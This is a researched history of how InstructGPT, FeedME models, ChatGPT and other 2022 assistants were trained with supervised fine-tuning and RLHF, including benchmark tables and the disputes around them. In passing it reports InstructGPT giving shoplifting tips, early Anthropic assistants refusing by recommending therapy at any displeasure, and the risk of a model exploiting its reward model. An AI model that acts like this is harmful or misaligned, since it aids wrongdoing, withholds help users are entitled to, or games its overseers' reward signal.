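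Lowe told Arize that demonstrations can change a model's behavior drastically, while rankings are better for fine adjustments. Ouyang added that RLHF doesn't strictly require demonstrations, since a base model with a few examples in its prompt may already write answers good enough to rank.

### Ranking several answers at once

For each ranking prompt, a labeler saw between four and nine answers, most from supervised models and some from models already trained with PPO. The labeler graded each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked all the answers, with ties allowed.

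A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 answers yield 6 pairs and 9 yield 36. The 33,000 ranking prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

These pairs are not independent, because each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on the same answer up to eight times in a single pass through the data. It overfit, matching its training pairs too closely and predicting new ones less well. The researchers fixed this by handling all the pairs from one prompt together. The reward model scores each answer once, and its parameters change only after the usual pairwise loss is averaged over all the pairs. The model also processes only nine answers instead of 36 pairs.

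The team used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT models of every size. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could sometimes predict preferences better, but its training was unstable. PPO also needs a second network that estimates how much reward to expect. The team started this network from a copy of the reward model, so a larger reward model would have greatly increased the compute needed for the whole process. The smaller model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers who had supplied its training data. Two labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have.

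### PPO and the alignment tax

In the last stage, the model received one customer prompt at a time, wrote an answer and got a score from the reward model. It did this 256,000 times, or about eight times per prompt, without any labelers. As in the summarization work, the KL penalty measured distance from a supervised model. Its coefficient β was only 0.02, so one extra point of reward could offset an increase of 50 in the logarithm of an answer's probability. For an answer of 100 tokens, that means making each token about 1.65 times as likely. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with β = 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

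PPO made the model worse at several standard academic tests. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax. They worried about it because a developer who has to give up useful abilities to get a well-behaved model may choose the badly behaved one. Their remedy, PPO-ptx, continues pretraining during reinforcement learning by adding a term to the objective:

average of R(x, y) + γ × average of log π(z)

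Here R(x, y) is the reward after the KL penalty, and π(z) is the probability the model assigns to *z*, a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. The team set γ, the weight given to predicting such passages, to 27.8. The model processed eight passages for every answer it wrote, which doubled the training time. The name "InstructGPT" usually refers to the models trained this way.

The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are for the 175-billion-parameter models with no examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some arithmetic. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a passage.

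| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The fix worked well on SQuADv2 and translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. On DROP it recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost. Most of that loss had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause it. With examples in the prompt, InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and trailed it by only 2 points on DROP.

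OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "we don't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities", which is too strong for these results. Jan Leike was more careful and acknowledged to Kahn that InstructGPT didn't perform quite as well as GPT-3 on some academic benchmarks.

The team tried raising the KL penalty on the smallest model, which would have been simpler than adding pretraining text. Even with the penalty at a hundred times its usual weight and GPT-3 itself as the reference model, the scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason for the incomplete recovery is that the penalty applies only to the model's answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve abilities that those prompts do not require.

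### What labelers preferred

For the main test, labelers compared answers to prompts from customers whose data the team had not used in training. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT won against every alternative of the same size:

| Opponent with 175 billion parameters | Share of comparisons in which labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt | 71 ± 4% |
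| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN data | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the T0 data | 79 ± 4% |

Labelers also judged that InstructGPT more often attempted the right task and kept to explicit limits, such as a request for no more than two paragraphs. On closed-domain tasks, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT invented content in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3, averaged over the three model sizes.

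The results for FLAN and T0 reflect the data as much as the training methods. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 900,000 examples from each collection and used the reward model to choose the best checkpoint from each run. More training would probably not have helped, because the reward model's scores for the FLAN model had stopped rising after about 400,000 examples. Both models beat plain GPT-3 and did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, but they did worse than the model trained on about 13,000 of the labelers' demonstrations. All three were trained by imitation, so the difference came from the examples they were trained on.

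The classification and question-answering tasks common in the academic collections made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Another 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming. Most of these requests have no single correct answer, so a researcher who wants an automatic score has to leave them out. Ouyang and colleagues also suspected that public datasets lack enough variety, at least in the kinds of inputs that interest real users. They thought the best training set would combine academic tasks with customers' prompts.

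### The 1.3-billion-parameter model

InstructGPT came in three sizes, and labelers liked the largest model best. The most widely repeated finding was that they preferred answers from the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from GPT-3, with 175 billion. Some reporters wrongly took this to mean that InstructGPT was a small model. Kahn described it as "a much smaller piece of software" with some 1.5 billion variables, and AIwire's *Latest OpenAI GPT-3 Research Finds That Larger Models Not Always Best* presented it as a single model with 1.3 billion parameters.

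The large model in this comparison was plain GPT-3, though a well-chosen prompt did not reverse the result. The small model had been through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two was responsible for its win.

For the largest models, a good prompt closed roughly half of the distance between GPT-3 and InstructGPT without any training, and supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together closed the rest. This estimate converts preference rates to the reward model's scale, where a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference. InstructGPT was preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time, a gap of 1.73, and to GPT-3 with a prompt 71% of the time, a gap of 0.90. Given the margins of error, the share for prompting could be anywhere from about 30% to 65%.

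The second half of the gain is harder to divide between supervised training and reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues compared all their models with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model and consistently ranked GPT-3 worst, followed by GPT-3 with a prompt, the supervised model and the PPO models. In the first version of the paper, they also reported that InstructGPT had a 73.4% win rate against "our baseline", presumably this supervised model. That would be a gap of 1.0 in log-odds, larger than the 0.90 between InstructGPT and GPT-3 with a prompt, so it would put the supervised model below the prompted one and contradict the ranking. Ouyang and colleagues left the figure out of the conference version, so it is not a sound basis for measuring what reinforcement learning added.

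*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) divides the gain another way, by estimating how many times more computing a developer would have had to use in pretraining to get the same improvement. For following instructions, it puts supervised fine-tuning at more than 30 times and reinforcement learning at more than a further 130 times, or over 3,900 times in total. The 130 figure is about the ratio of 175 billion parameters to 1.3 billion. Under this method, a gain of that size means that the smallest model with reinforcement learning did at least as well as the largest model with supervised fine-tuning alone.

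This result is more interesting than the one in the headlines, because both models had trained on demonstrations and only one had also trained on rewards. It suggests that at the smallest size, reinforcement learning raised labelers' ratings more than a 135-fold increase in parameters did for a supervised model. But figures like 3,900 are easy to misread, because if making a model larger hardly improves its ratings, even a modest improvement from another source is equivalent to an enormous amount of pretraining. Davidson and colleagues did not have high confidence in any single estimate, and they found that the same training produced no gain on many academic benchmarks.

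The comparison also does not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. The supervised model trained on 1,430 customer prompts, while the reward model trained on more than 26,000 and PPO used another 31,000. Since the test consisted of customer prompts, some of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage may come from greater exposure to the kind of request in the test.

The small model also lacked the large model's abilities. Ouyang and colleagues report that the small InstructGPT scored 55 on HellaSwag and 26 on translation, while the large GPT-3 scored 78 and 39. The large model had more knowledge and ability, but it often did not use them to do what the user asked. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than even a GPT-3 of the same size.

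The added pretraining may have caused that last result. By an automatic measure, the small model gave true answers 55% of the time after ordinary PPO but only 30% after PPO-ptx, close to GPT-3's 31%. The researchers acknowledge that this measure exaggerated the gains from PPO, so the real difference was probably smaller. They also warn that pretraining on text that contains unwanted behavior can bring that behavior back.

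### What the training cost

Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second, sustained for a day.

| Training run, 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.6% |

PPO-ptx used about twelve times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning, but both used far less than pretraining. A developer who already had GPT-3 could get a model that customers found much more useful with less than 2% of the original computing, while a model a hundred times larger would have been far beyond anyone's budget. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that more spending on this kind of training was a better investment than a larger model, at least for the tasks their customers had. Leike told AIwire that alignment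 made the models more useful than "training a 100x larger model".

Running costs also matter to a company. The computing needed to write each token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a small model that users like can serve many more requests on the same machines. If 1.3 billion parameters had been enough for customers' purposes, the computing needed for each request would have fallen more than a hundredfold. The test scores above suggest that they were enough for only some of those purposes.

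*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that this comparison covers computing but leaves out the cost of collecting human labels. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) puts the human feedback at about 20,000 hours, which is ten people working full time for a year, or 500 hours for each of 40 labelers. If the wage were $20 an hour, an arbitrary figure, that would come to about $400,000. Ouyang and colleagues did not report what they paid, but most of the labelers who answered a survey agreed that the pay was fair. The hours don't include the researchers' time for writing instructions, answering questions and checking work.

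OpenAI explained the large effect of so little training by saying that GPT-3 already had the necessary abilities and that the extra training "unlocks" them. Fine-tuning on less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining can't teach a model much that is new, but it can teach it to treat a prompt as a request. InstructGPT's behavior outside its training data fits this account. About 96% of the data was in English, yet the largest model could write the French story about a time-traveling frog that GPT-3 had failed to write, and it answered questions about computer code more reliably than GPT-3. But when the researchers asked for a similar story in Swedish, the model wrote it almost entirely in English.

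### Truth, toxicity and bias

OpenAI presented InstructGPT as safer and more useful than GPT-3, but the evidence for its safety was mixed. Ouyang and colleagues first wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results section they called the improvement "small but significant". In the conference version, they claimed only that it gave such answers more often. The fall in invented content from 41% to 21% is better evidence because it was measured on tasks customers set.

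The team tested for toxicity by having the models complete the beginnings of sentences, some of which were offensive. InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at following instructions to be either respectful or offensive. When the prompt asked for a respectful completion, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without that request, the two were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT's output was more toxic, with an average score of 0.40 against GPT-3's 0.29 for the largest models.

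To measure bias, the researchers used pairs of sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that he had completed the repair" and the same sentence with "she". They scored how evenly each model divided probability between the two versions, with 1 meaning that it had no preference. On these sentences about occupations, the largest InstructGPT scored 0.737, effectively no better than the largest GPT-3 at 0.735. With an instruction to be respectful and unbiased, GPT-3's score rose to 0.80 while InstructGPT's fell to 0.70. Ouyang and colleagues thought that InstructGPT might be more certain of its choices, whether or not they match a stereotype, which would lower its score.

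Much of this follows from the team telling labelers during training to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers chose this order because deciding what a model should refuse raised questions they wanted to leave for later. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT recommended choosing a less busy part of the store and taking small items. For the final evaluation, the team told labelers that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness for most tasks, so the preference tests applied a somewhat different standard from the one the reward model had learned.

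The instructions probably also led InstructGPT to hedge. When the researchers asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that no one could predict this accurately and listed several factors, such as the density of the cannonball. They had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the reward model apparently learned to favor hedging in general. InstructGPT also tended to go along with false premises, presumably because few training prompts contained one. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

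### Whose preferences the model learned

The team selected labelers with a test of how closely they agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, and how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts. It also asked candidates which cultural groups they could recognize sensitive speech about. Of the 19 labelers who later answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The labelers were mostly English speakers and followed instructions written by OpenAI. Lowe told Arize that the resulting model was aligned to "the average labeler" and the researchers, and that he wanted to move beyond this.

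The labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, the same rate as among the researchers in the summarization work. Agreement by chance would be 50%. If every comparison were equally hard, each labeler would have sided with the majority about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. To save money, the team had only one labeler judge most of the comparisons, so perhaps one in six records a minority view. Some of these will be careless mistakes and others real differences of taste or values, but the team can't tell which from a single judgment. Training on all these judgments moves the model toward whatever most labelers prefer.

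Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers to test whether the model had learned only the tastes of the first. The new labelers had supplied no training data and had not taken the selection test, but they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. They agreed with one another on 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the first group did. The researchers also divided the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four, and used the models to predict the fifth group's choices. Accuracy was 69.6%, not far below the 72.4% for labelers whose data the models had seen. Both checks show that the preferences were not unique to a few individuals. But the new labelers came from the same two companies, so the checks don't establish that the wider public would agree.

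The prompts were also a selective sample. For most of the project, people had to get off a waitlist to use OpenAI's API, and the first names on it came from OpenAI's employees. The Playground prompts came from people who had chosen to try an Instruct model and were writing instructions for it, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. Many of these gave GPT-3 a pattern to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that stops after the second. The results did not change significantly, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than on the other prompts. This is one of the most convincing findings in the paper, because people had written these prompts to suit GPT-3.

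The labelers had not written the prompts, so they had to guess from the text alone what a customer wanted, without knowing what the answer was for. They skipped prompts that were too unclear. A customer who uses a model every day may also notice things that a labeler grading single answers doesn't. By August 2022, OpenAI had reported that customers on average preferred InstructGPT to the base models, but that some found its answers "significantly less creative", a fault the company had not discovered through its benchmarks.

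## What companies deployed during 2022

On January 27, 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on its API. It said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product, and it named RLHF as the "core technique" behind the models. In a footnote, OpenAI said it had trained the API versions on the same human feedback data using a "similar but slightly different" method, which it would describe in a forthcoming publication.

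Few readers noticed the footnote, and Axios reported that the model from the research was now the default on the API. The name "InstructGPT" was also confusing, because OpenAI said the InstructGPT models had been in beta for more than a year, but the first models in that beta, from January 2021, were trained only with supervised learning.

By the end of November 2022, OpenAI had published a "model index for researchers" that listed how it had trained each model on the API. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, used the index to trace how the main models were related:

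| Model on the API | Base model | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002, trained on text and computer code | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | code-davinci-002 | PPO against a reward model |

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on November 28, two days before ChatGPT. The company's best-known instruction-following models of the previous ten months were trained with supervised fine-tuning.

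### How FeedME works

FeedME stands for "feedback made easy". OpenAI's description of it is a single line in the index, which amounts to this procedure:

1. Labelers write demonstrations.
2. Existing models write answers to prompts, and labelers grade the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 7.
3. OpenAI keeps the answers graded 7 and discards the others.
4. The base model goes through supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations and the kept answers.

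Jan Leike said that the graded answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any.

The kept answers are what place FeedME between imitation and RLHF. Let a(x, y) be the chance that a labeler gives answer *y* a 7. If a single model with probabilities ρ wrote all the answers, those that survive the filter appear in the proportions

q(y | x) = ρ(y | x) a(x, y) / Z

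and a model that imitates them perfectly will have these probabilities. This is the exact solution of the RLHF objective with a(x, y) in place of exp(r/β). The two methods would therefore produce the same model if the reward were β log a(x, y). Take the earlier example of three answers, and suppose that labelers give a 7 to answer A 10% of the time, to B 30% and to C 60%:

| Answer | Starting probability | Chance of a 7 | After one round | After two rounds |
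|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10% | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.3 | 30% | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.1 | 60% | 0.29 | 0.52 |

In the second round, labelers grade answers from the newly trained model. Each further round has the same effect as lowering β in RLHF, so repeated filtering would eventually give C almost all the probability. For that reason, some researchers count such filtering as reinforcement learning, while others object that the training step is still ordinary imitation.

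In practice, the methods differ more than the formula suggests. FeedME needs a person to grade every answer, whereas in RLHF the reward model does the grading. FeedME also discards answers graded 6 along with those graded 1, so the model learns nothing from the difference between them. But FeedME has no reward model for the language model to exploit. OpenAI did not say whether any of the graded answers came from models trained with RLHF. If they did, text-davinci-002 was partly imitating an RLHF model and may have picked up some of its behavior.

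*SuperHF* (2023) describes a rough public imitation of FeedME. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on the preferred answer from each of 49,516 pairs. RLHF starting from plain LLaMA failed to raise the average reward on new prompts, and RLHF starting from the FeedME version raised it only marginally. The result fits the view that the supervised stage matters a great deal, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's models, because being the better of two answers is a much lower standard than a rating of 7 out of 7, and because reinforcement learning is hard to tune.

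### Mode collapse and a mistaken cause

Researchers outside OpenAI were studying text-davinci-002 as an example of what RLHF does to a model. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. Mode collapse here means that a model puts nearly all of its probability on one answer when many would be acceptable.

In the essay's examples, when asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 wrote almost the same reply each time, saying that there is no one answer, and often gave more than 99% probability to the next token. When the author edited the reply partway through, the model often returned to the same closing sentence, sometimes word for word. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the original GPT-3 spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly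 favored 97.

Several sources then told the author that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. Blaming RLHF had been reasonable, since reinforcement learning with a small β favors whichever answer scores highest. The author had also discussed the behavior with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had questioned the cause. The author changed the title, added a correction at the top and published a separate notice, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, apologizing for helping to spread the error.

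Once text-davinci-003 was available, two other researchers at Conjecture tested it as a model that had actually been trained with RLHF. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, they reported that the preference for 97 disappeared. Across several prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently give more varied answers than the two fine-tuned models. They suggested that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model near its starting point, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

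That explanation is doubtful, because developers often set the penalty very low, as OpenAI had for InstructGPT. Anthropic used a penalty coefficient β of only 0.001 in its RLHF work that year and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Readers of the follow-up raised another objection. One who had generated a lot of poetry with both models found text-davinci-003 far more repetitive than text-davinci-002. He argued that a model can have many plausible choices for each next word and still end every story in the same place, and that measuring single tokens would miss this repetition. The researchers agreed that the phenomenon was hard to measure.

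Supervised fine-tuning can produce mode collapse, as it did in text-davinci-002. These experiments don't show whether RLHF makes it worse. Developers also intend some narrowing of a model's answers. A model that assigns a claim an 80% probability of being true should answer "probably" every time, whereas a base model that imitates a range of writers might answer "yes" four times in five and "no" otherwise.

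### Whether OpenAI misled its readers

In a forum thread active in February 2025, one writer accused OpenAI of lying about which of its models used RLHF. The accusation rests mainly on the January 2022 announcement, which would naturally lead a reader to conclude that the default models had been trained with RLHF. The writer challenged others to name anyone who had understood the situation correctly before the index came out. In November 2022, even Scale AI (2022), which supplied human feedback to OpenAI, was still referring readers to OpenAI's announcement and the InstructGPT paper for how the default models "were developed".

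Others replied that OpenAI had never said text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper. The footnote was there from the first day, and the index eventually listed the method for each model. But they conceded that the mistake was easy to make and that OpenAI as an organization had done little to correct it, although some of its researchers had.

It is fair to call this misleading, though the footnote makes it hard to call it a lie. The method described as "slightly different" used no reward model and no reinforcement learning. There is no public evidence that OpenAI intended the confusion, which affected research for most of a year. Papers from 2022 that attribute the behavior of "InstructGPT" to RLHF may be based on a model trained without it, so it is worth checking which model was tested.

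### Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003

The two models are tempting to compare because both came from the same base model, but one was trained with FeedME and the other with PPO. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* appeared two days after text-davinci-003 and tested both models on restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, short summaries and poems. Scale AI had provided feedback for the new model, so it had an interest in a good result.

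In *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) gave the models 100 news articles, each with a specific request, such as a timeline of one person's experiences. For each request, annotators ranked five summaries, four from language models and one edited by a person. A summary's score is 5 minus the number of summaries ranked above it. Ye and colleagues used 21 academic datasets, including one on reviewers' opinions of particular laptop features.

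| Test | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, four examples in the prompt (Scale AI) | 91.6% | 87.2% |
| Length of a "one-sentence" summary (Scale AI) | 23 words | 42 words |
| Requested summaries, overall score (Liu and colleagues) | 2.34 | 3.24 |
| Requested summaries, score for leaving nothing out | 2.60 | 3.70 |
| Requested summaries, score for relevance | 3.44 | 3.71 |
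| Requested summaries without factual errors | 64% | 71% |
| Laptop reviews, no examples (Ye and colleagues) | 86.4% | 83.8% |
| Laptop reviews, three examples | 85.4% | 85.9% |

People clearly preferred text-davinci-003's writing, but it was no better than text-davinci-002 at classification when the prompt contained examples. The difference on Yelp was 11 reviews out of 250, which could be chance. Scale AI found that when the prompt had no examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002, and about as accurate as text-davinci-002 was with four examples. It was also much better at rhyme and meter. Ye and colleagues found the two models comparable on most of their tasks, and concluded that RLHF makes answers more like a person's without adding much ability to understand language. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, Leike similarly said that text-davinci-003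 scored higher on human preference "without being fundamentally more capable" than the underlying model.

Length explains some of the preference for text-davinci-003. Scale AI found that the model wrote about 65% more under identical prompts. In the study by Liu and colleagues, its largest gain was in completeness, which annotators' overall rankings followed more closely than relevance. But its relevance score also rose slightly, although extra length should have lowered it.

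It is harder to say how much of the difference came from PPO. OpenAI warned in its index that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so even models trained with the same method might have used different data. Text-davinci-003 was the newer model and could draw on more human feedback. It had probably also gone through supervised fine-tuning before PPO, as the models in the paper had, so the comparison may be between supervised training alone and supervised training followed by PPO. RLHF also did not guarantee a high rating. The same annotators gave OpenAI's later chat model gpt-3.5-turbo, which was also trained with RLHF, only 2.90 overall.

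FeedME also had an alignment tax. Ye and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 did no better than its base model on most tasks and sometimes did worse, especially when the prompt included examples. On laptop reviews with three examples, the base model scored 97%, nearly 12 points higher, though they tested it on only 100 items.

### Anthropic's assistant

Several other developers trained assistants or chatbots in 2022, and their methods varied more than the later dominance of RLHF might suggest.

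| Model | Announced | Training after pretraining | Public access in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | January* | Supervised, on ratings | Small trial from August |
| GopherCite (DeepMind) | March | Supervised, then RLHF | None |
| Anthropic's assistant | April | Imitation of a prompt, then RLHF | None |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | August | Supervised | Open to adults in the US |
| Sparrow (DeepMind) | September | Supervised, then RLHF | None |
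| Flan-PaLM (Google) | October | Instruction tuning | None, but smaller models downloadable |
| Galactica (Meta) | November | None | Demo online for three days |

*Google had first shown LaMDA in 2021 and published its training method in January 2022.

Anthropic relied most heavily on reinforcement learning. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used no written demonstrations in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They began with a 52-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to behave as if a long prompt of sample conversations preceded every request. Paid workers then chatted with it about anything they liked and chose between two replies at each turn. In a separate task, the workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two. The researchers reversed those choices when training the reward model.

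Anthropic's researchers chose human feedback because they expected it to be most useful where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". They let their workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, which led to lower agreement. The researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of comparisons, versus 77% in OpenAI's summarization work. The workers also often preferred replies with broken web links.

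Workers clearly preferred the RLHF models to the starting model, the paper's closest equivalent to a supervised baseline. They also preferred the final model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues cautioned that this result may not reflect performance on real tasks. The experiment didn't include a model fine-tuned on the writers' conversations, so it doesn't show how well a model trained on good demonstrations would have performed.

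For about five weeks, the team retrained its models roughly weekly and had workers talk to the newest ones, so that the reward model kept learning from the kind of answers it had to score. To control for the amount of data, the researchers trained two models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came only from conversations with the starting model, while the other also included conversations with improved models. Workers preferred the model trained on the mixed set. Workers' choices also became harder to predict as the models improved. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between the starting model's replies but only 67% of choices between replies from the RLHF models.

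The researchers noticed that during much of training the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They reasoned that if training moves the model a small distance δ, the reward changes in proportion to δ, because the starting model was not at a peak of the reward. KL divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so it grows in proportion to δ². The reward therefore grows with √KL, and doubling the gain requires about four times the divergence. They conjectured that training in this range might mostly be bringing out behavior the model already had.

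Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did worse than chance on the other. Some early versions of the assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusing is an easy way to be harmless. Workers had also picked the worse reply at each turn, so later turns contained few examples of a skillful answer to a harmful request. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

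Bai and colleagues also reported a smaller alignment tax than OpenAI had. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on standard tests when the prompt contained no examples and did about as well as before when it did, while smaller models got worse. They argued that there was "little reason to deploy models" without alignment training. Anthropic nevertheless did not open its assistant to the public in 2022, although it published its helpfulness comparisons. *Constitutional AI*, published that December, still used RLHF to train the helpful models from which its new safety method started.

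### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind, Google's sister company, used RLHF for question answering in GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that supports its answers with quotations from web pages. The quotations were meant to let people check a claim without researching it themselves, and they also made the labelers' job easier. Labelers judged its answers acceptable and well supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of requests for explanations. When the model could decline the third of questions it was least sure of, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. The best results relied on best-of-n selection, which had also worked better than PPO in WebGPT.

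DeepMind's Sparrow applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to conversation. DeepMind used human feedback because it is difficult to specify what makes a dialogue good. Labelers compared replies for overall quality and separately tried to make the model break one of 23 rules, such as a ban on pretending to be human. Sparrow broke the rules in 8% of these attempts, about a third of the rate for the same base model with only a prompt. A prompted model is a weaker baseline than one with supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison measures the effect of the whole training process, not reinforcement learning alone.

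Google's own language model teams stayed with supervised methods. For LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter chatbot, people rated individual replies for qualities such as good sense and safety. Bai and colleagues noted that their own work used comparisons and reinforcement learning, whereas LaMDA used these absolute ratings and supervised learning. Google fine-tuned LaMDA both to write replies and to predict their ratings. In use, the model wrote several candidates, dropped those with low predicted safety and returned the remaining one with the best predicted ratings. This was close to best-of-n selection, though Google never used reinforcement learning to train LaMDA to write replies with higher predicted ratings. Google said it added the fine-tuning because making models larger improved their conversation but did much less for safety and factual accuracy.

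Flan-PaLM scaled up FLAN's instruction tuning to 1,836 tasks and a base model of 540 billion parameters. Google emphasized that this took only about 0.2% of the compute used for pretraining. Flan-PaLM's average score on a group of difficult benchmarks was 9.4 points higher than the base model's. On 190 open-ended requests, people preferred its answers to the base model's 79% of the time, even though its training included no human preferences. This is good evidence that instruction tuning helps with open-ended writing. Google did not compare Flan-PaLM with an RLHF version of the same model, so the result does not show whether training with rewards would have helped more.

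### Meta's public chatbots

Meta was more willing to let the public try its models. BlenderBot 3, with 175 billion parameters, could search the web and remember earlier conversations. Meta trained it by supervised fine-tuning on many dialogue datasets and reported that people rated it 31% higher than its predecessor. In August, Meta opened the chatbot to American adults, partly to collect their feedback, because ordinary users and paid workers talk about different things. Meta planned to improve later versions with that feedback and had already tested a supervised method that also uses replies people dislike.

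Meta trained Galactica on scientific papers, reference works and similar text, and mixed questions and instructions into the pretraining data so that it could perform tasks without later fine-tuning. Meta withdrew the online demo in November after users complained that it made things up. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* contrasts this with the success of ChatGPT two weeks later and attributes the difference to RLHF. But Galactica also lacked supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, and Meta had presented it as a tool for science, where invented facts do particular harm. BlenderBot 3 is the better example of a public chatbot trained by imitation, although its base model was different from ChatGPT's.

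## The release of ChatGPT and the dispute over why it succeeded

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022, two days after releasing text-davinci-003. It trained both models with RLHF, starting from base models in the GPT-3.5 series. But text-davinci-003 was an upgrade for developers who paid to use the API, while anyone with an account could ask ChatGPT questions for free on a web page. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Researchers still disagree about how much of this success was due to RLHF.

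### Training on conversations

OpenAI never published a paper on ChatGPT. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, "with slight differences in the data collection setup", and described the process briefly:

1. Labelers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could draw on replies that a model suggested.
2. OpenAI turned the older InstructGPT data into dialogues, mixed it with the new conversations and used the mixture for supervised fine-tuning of a GPT-3.5 model.
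3. Labelers chatted with the resulting model. OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives and asked labelers to rank them.
4. OpenAI trained reward models on the rankings and then trained the chatbot against them with PPO.

OpenAI repeated this process several times, which let labelers rank replies from newer versions of the chatbot. It did not say how many conversations, rankings or rounds it used.

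InstructGPT's labelers had mostly judged answers to single requests, whereas ChatGPT's ranked replies in the middle of a conversation, so a reply could rank higher by taking account of what the user had said earlier. Labelers writing demonstrations could also accept or edit replies suggested by a model, so the demonstrations were not purely human work.

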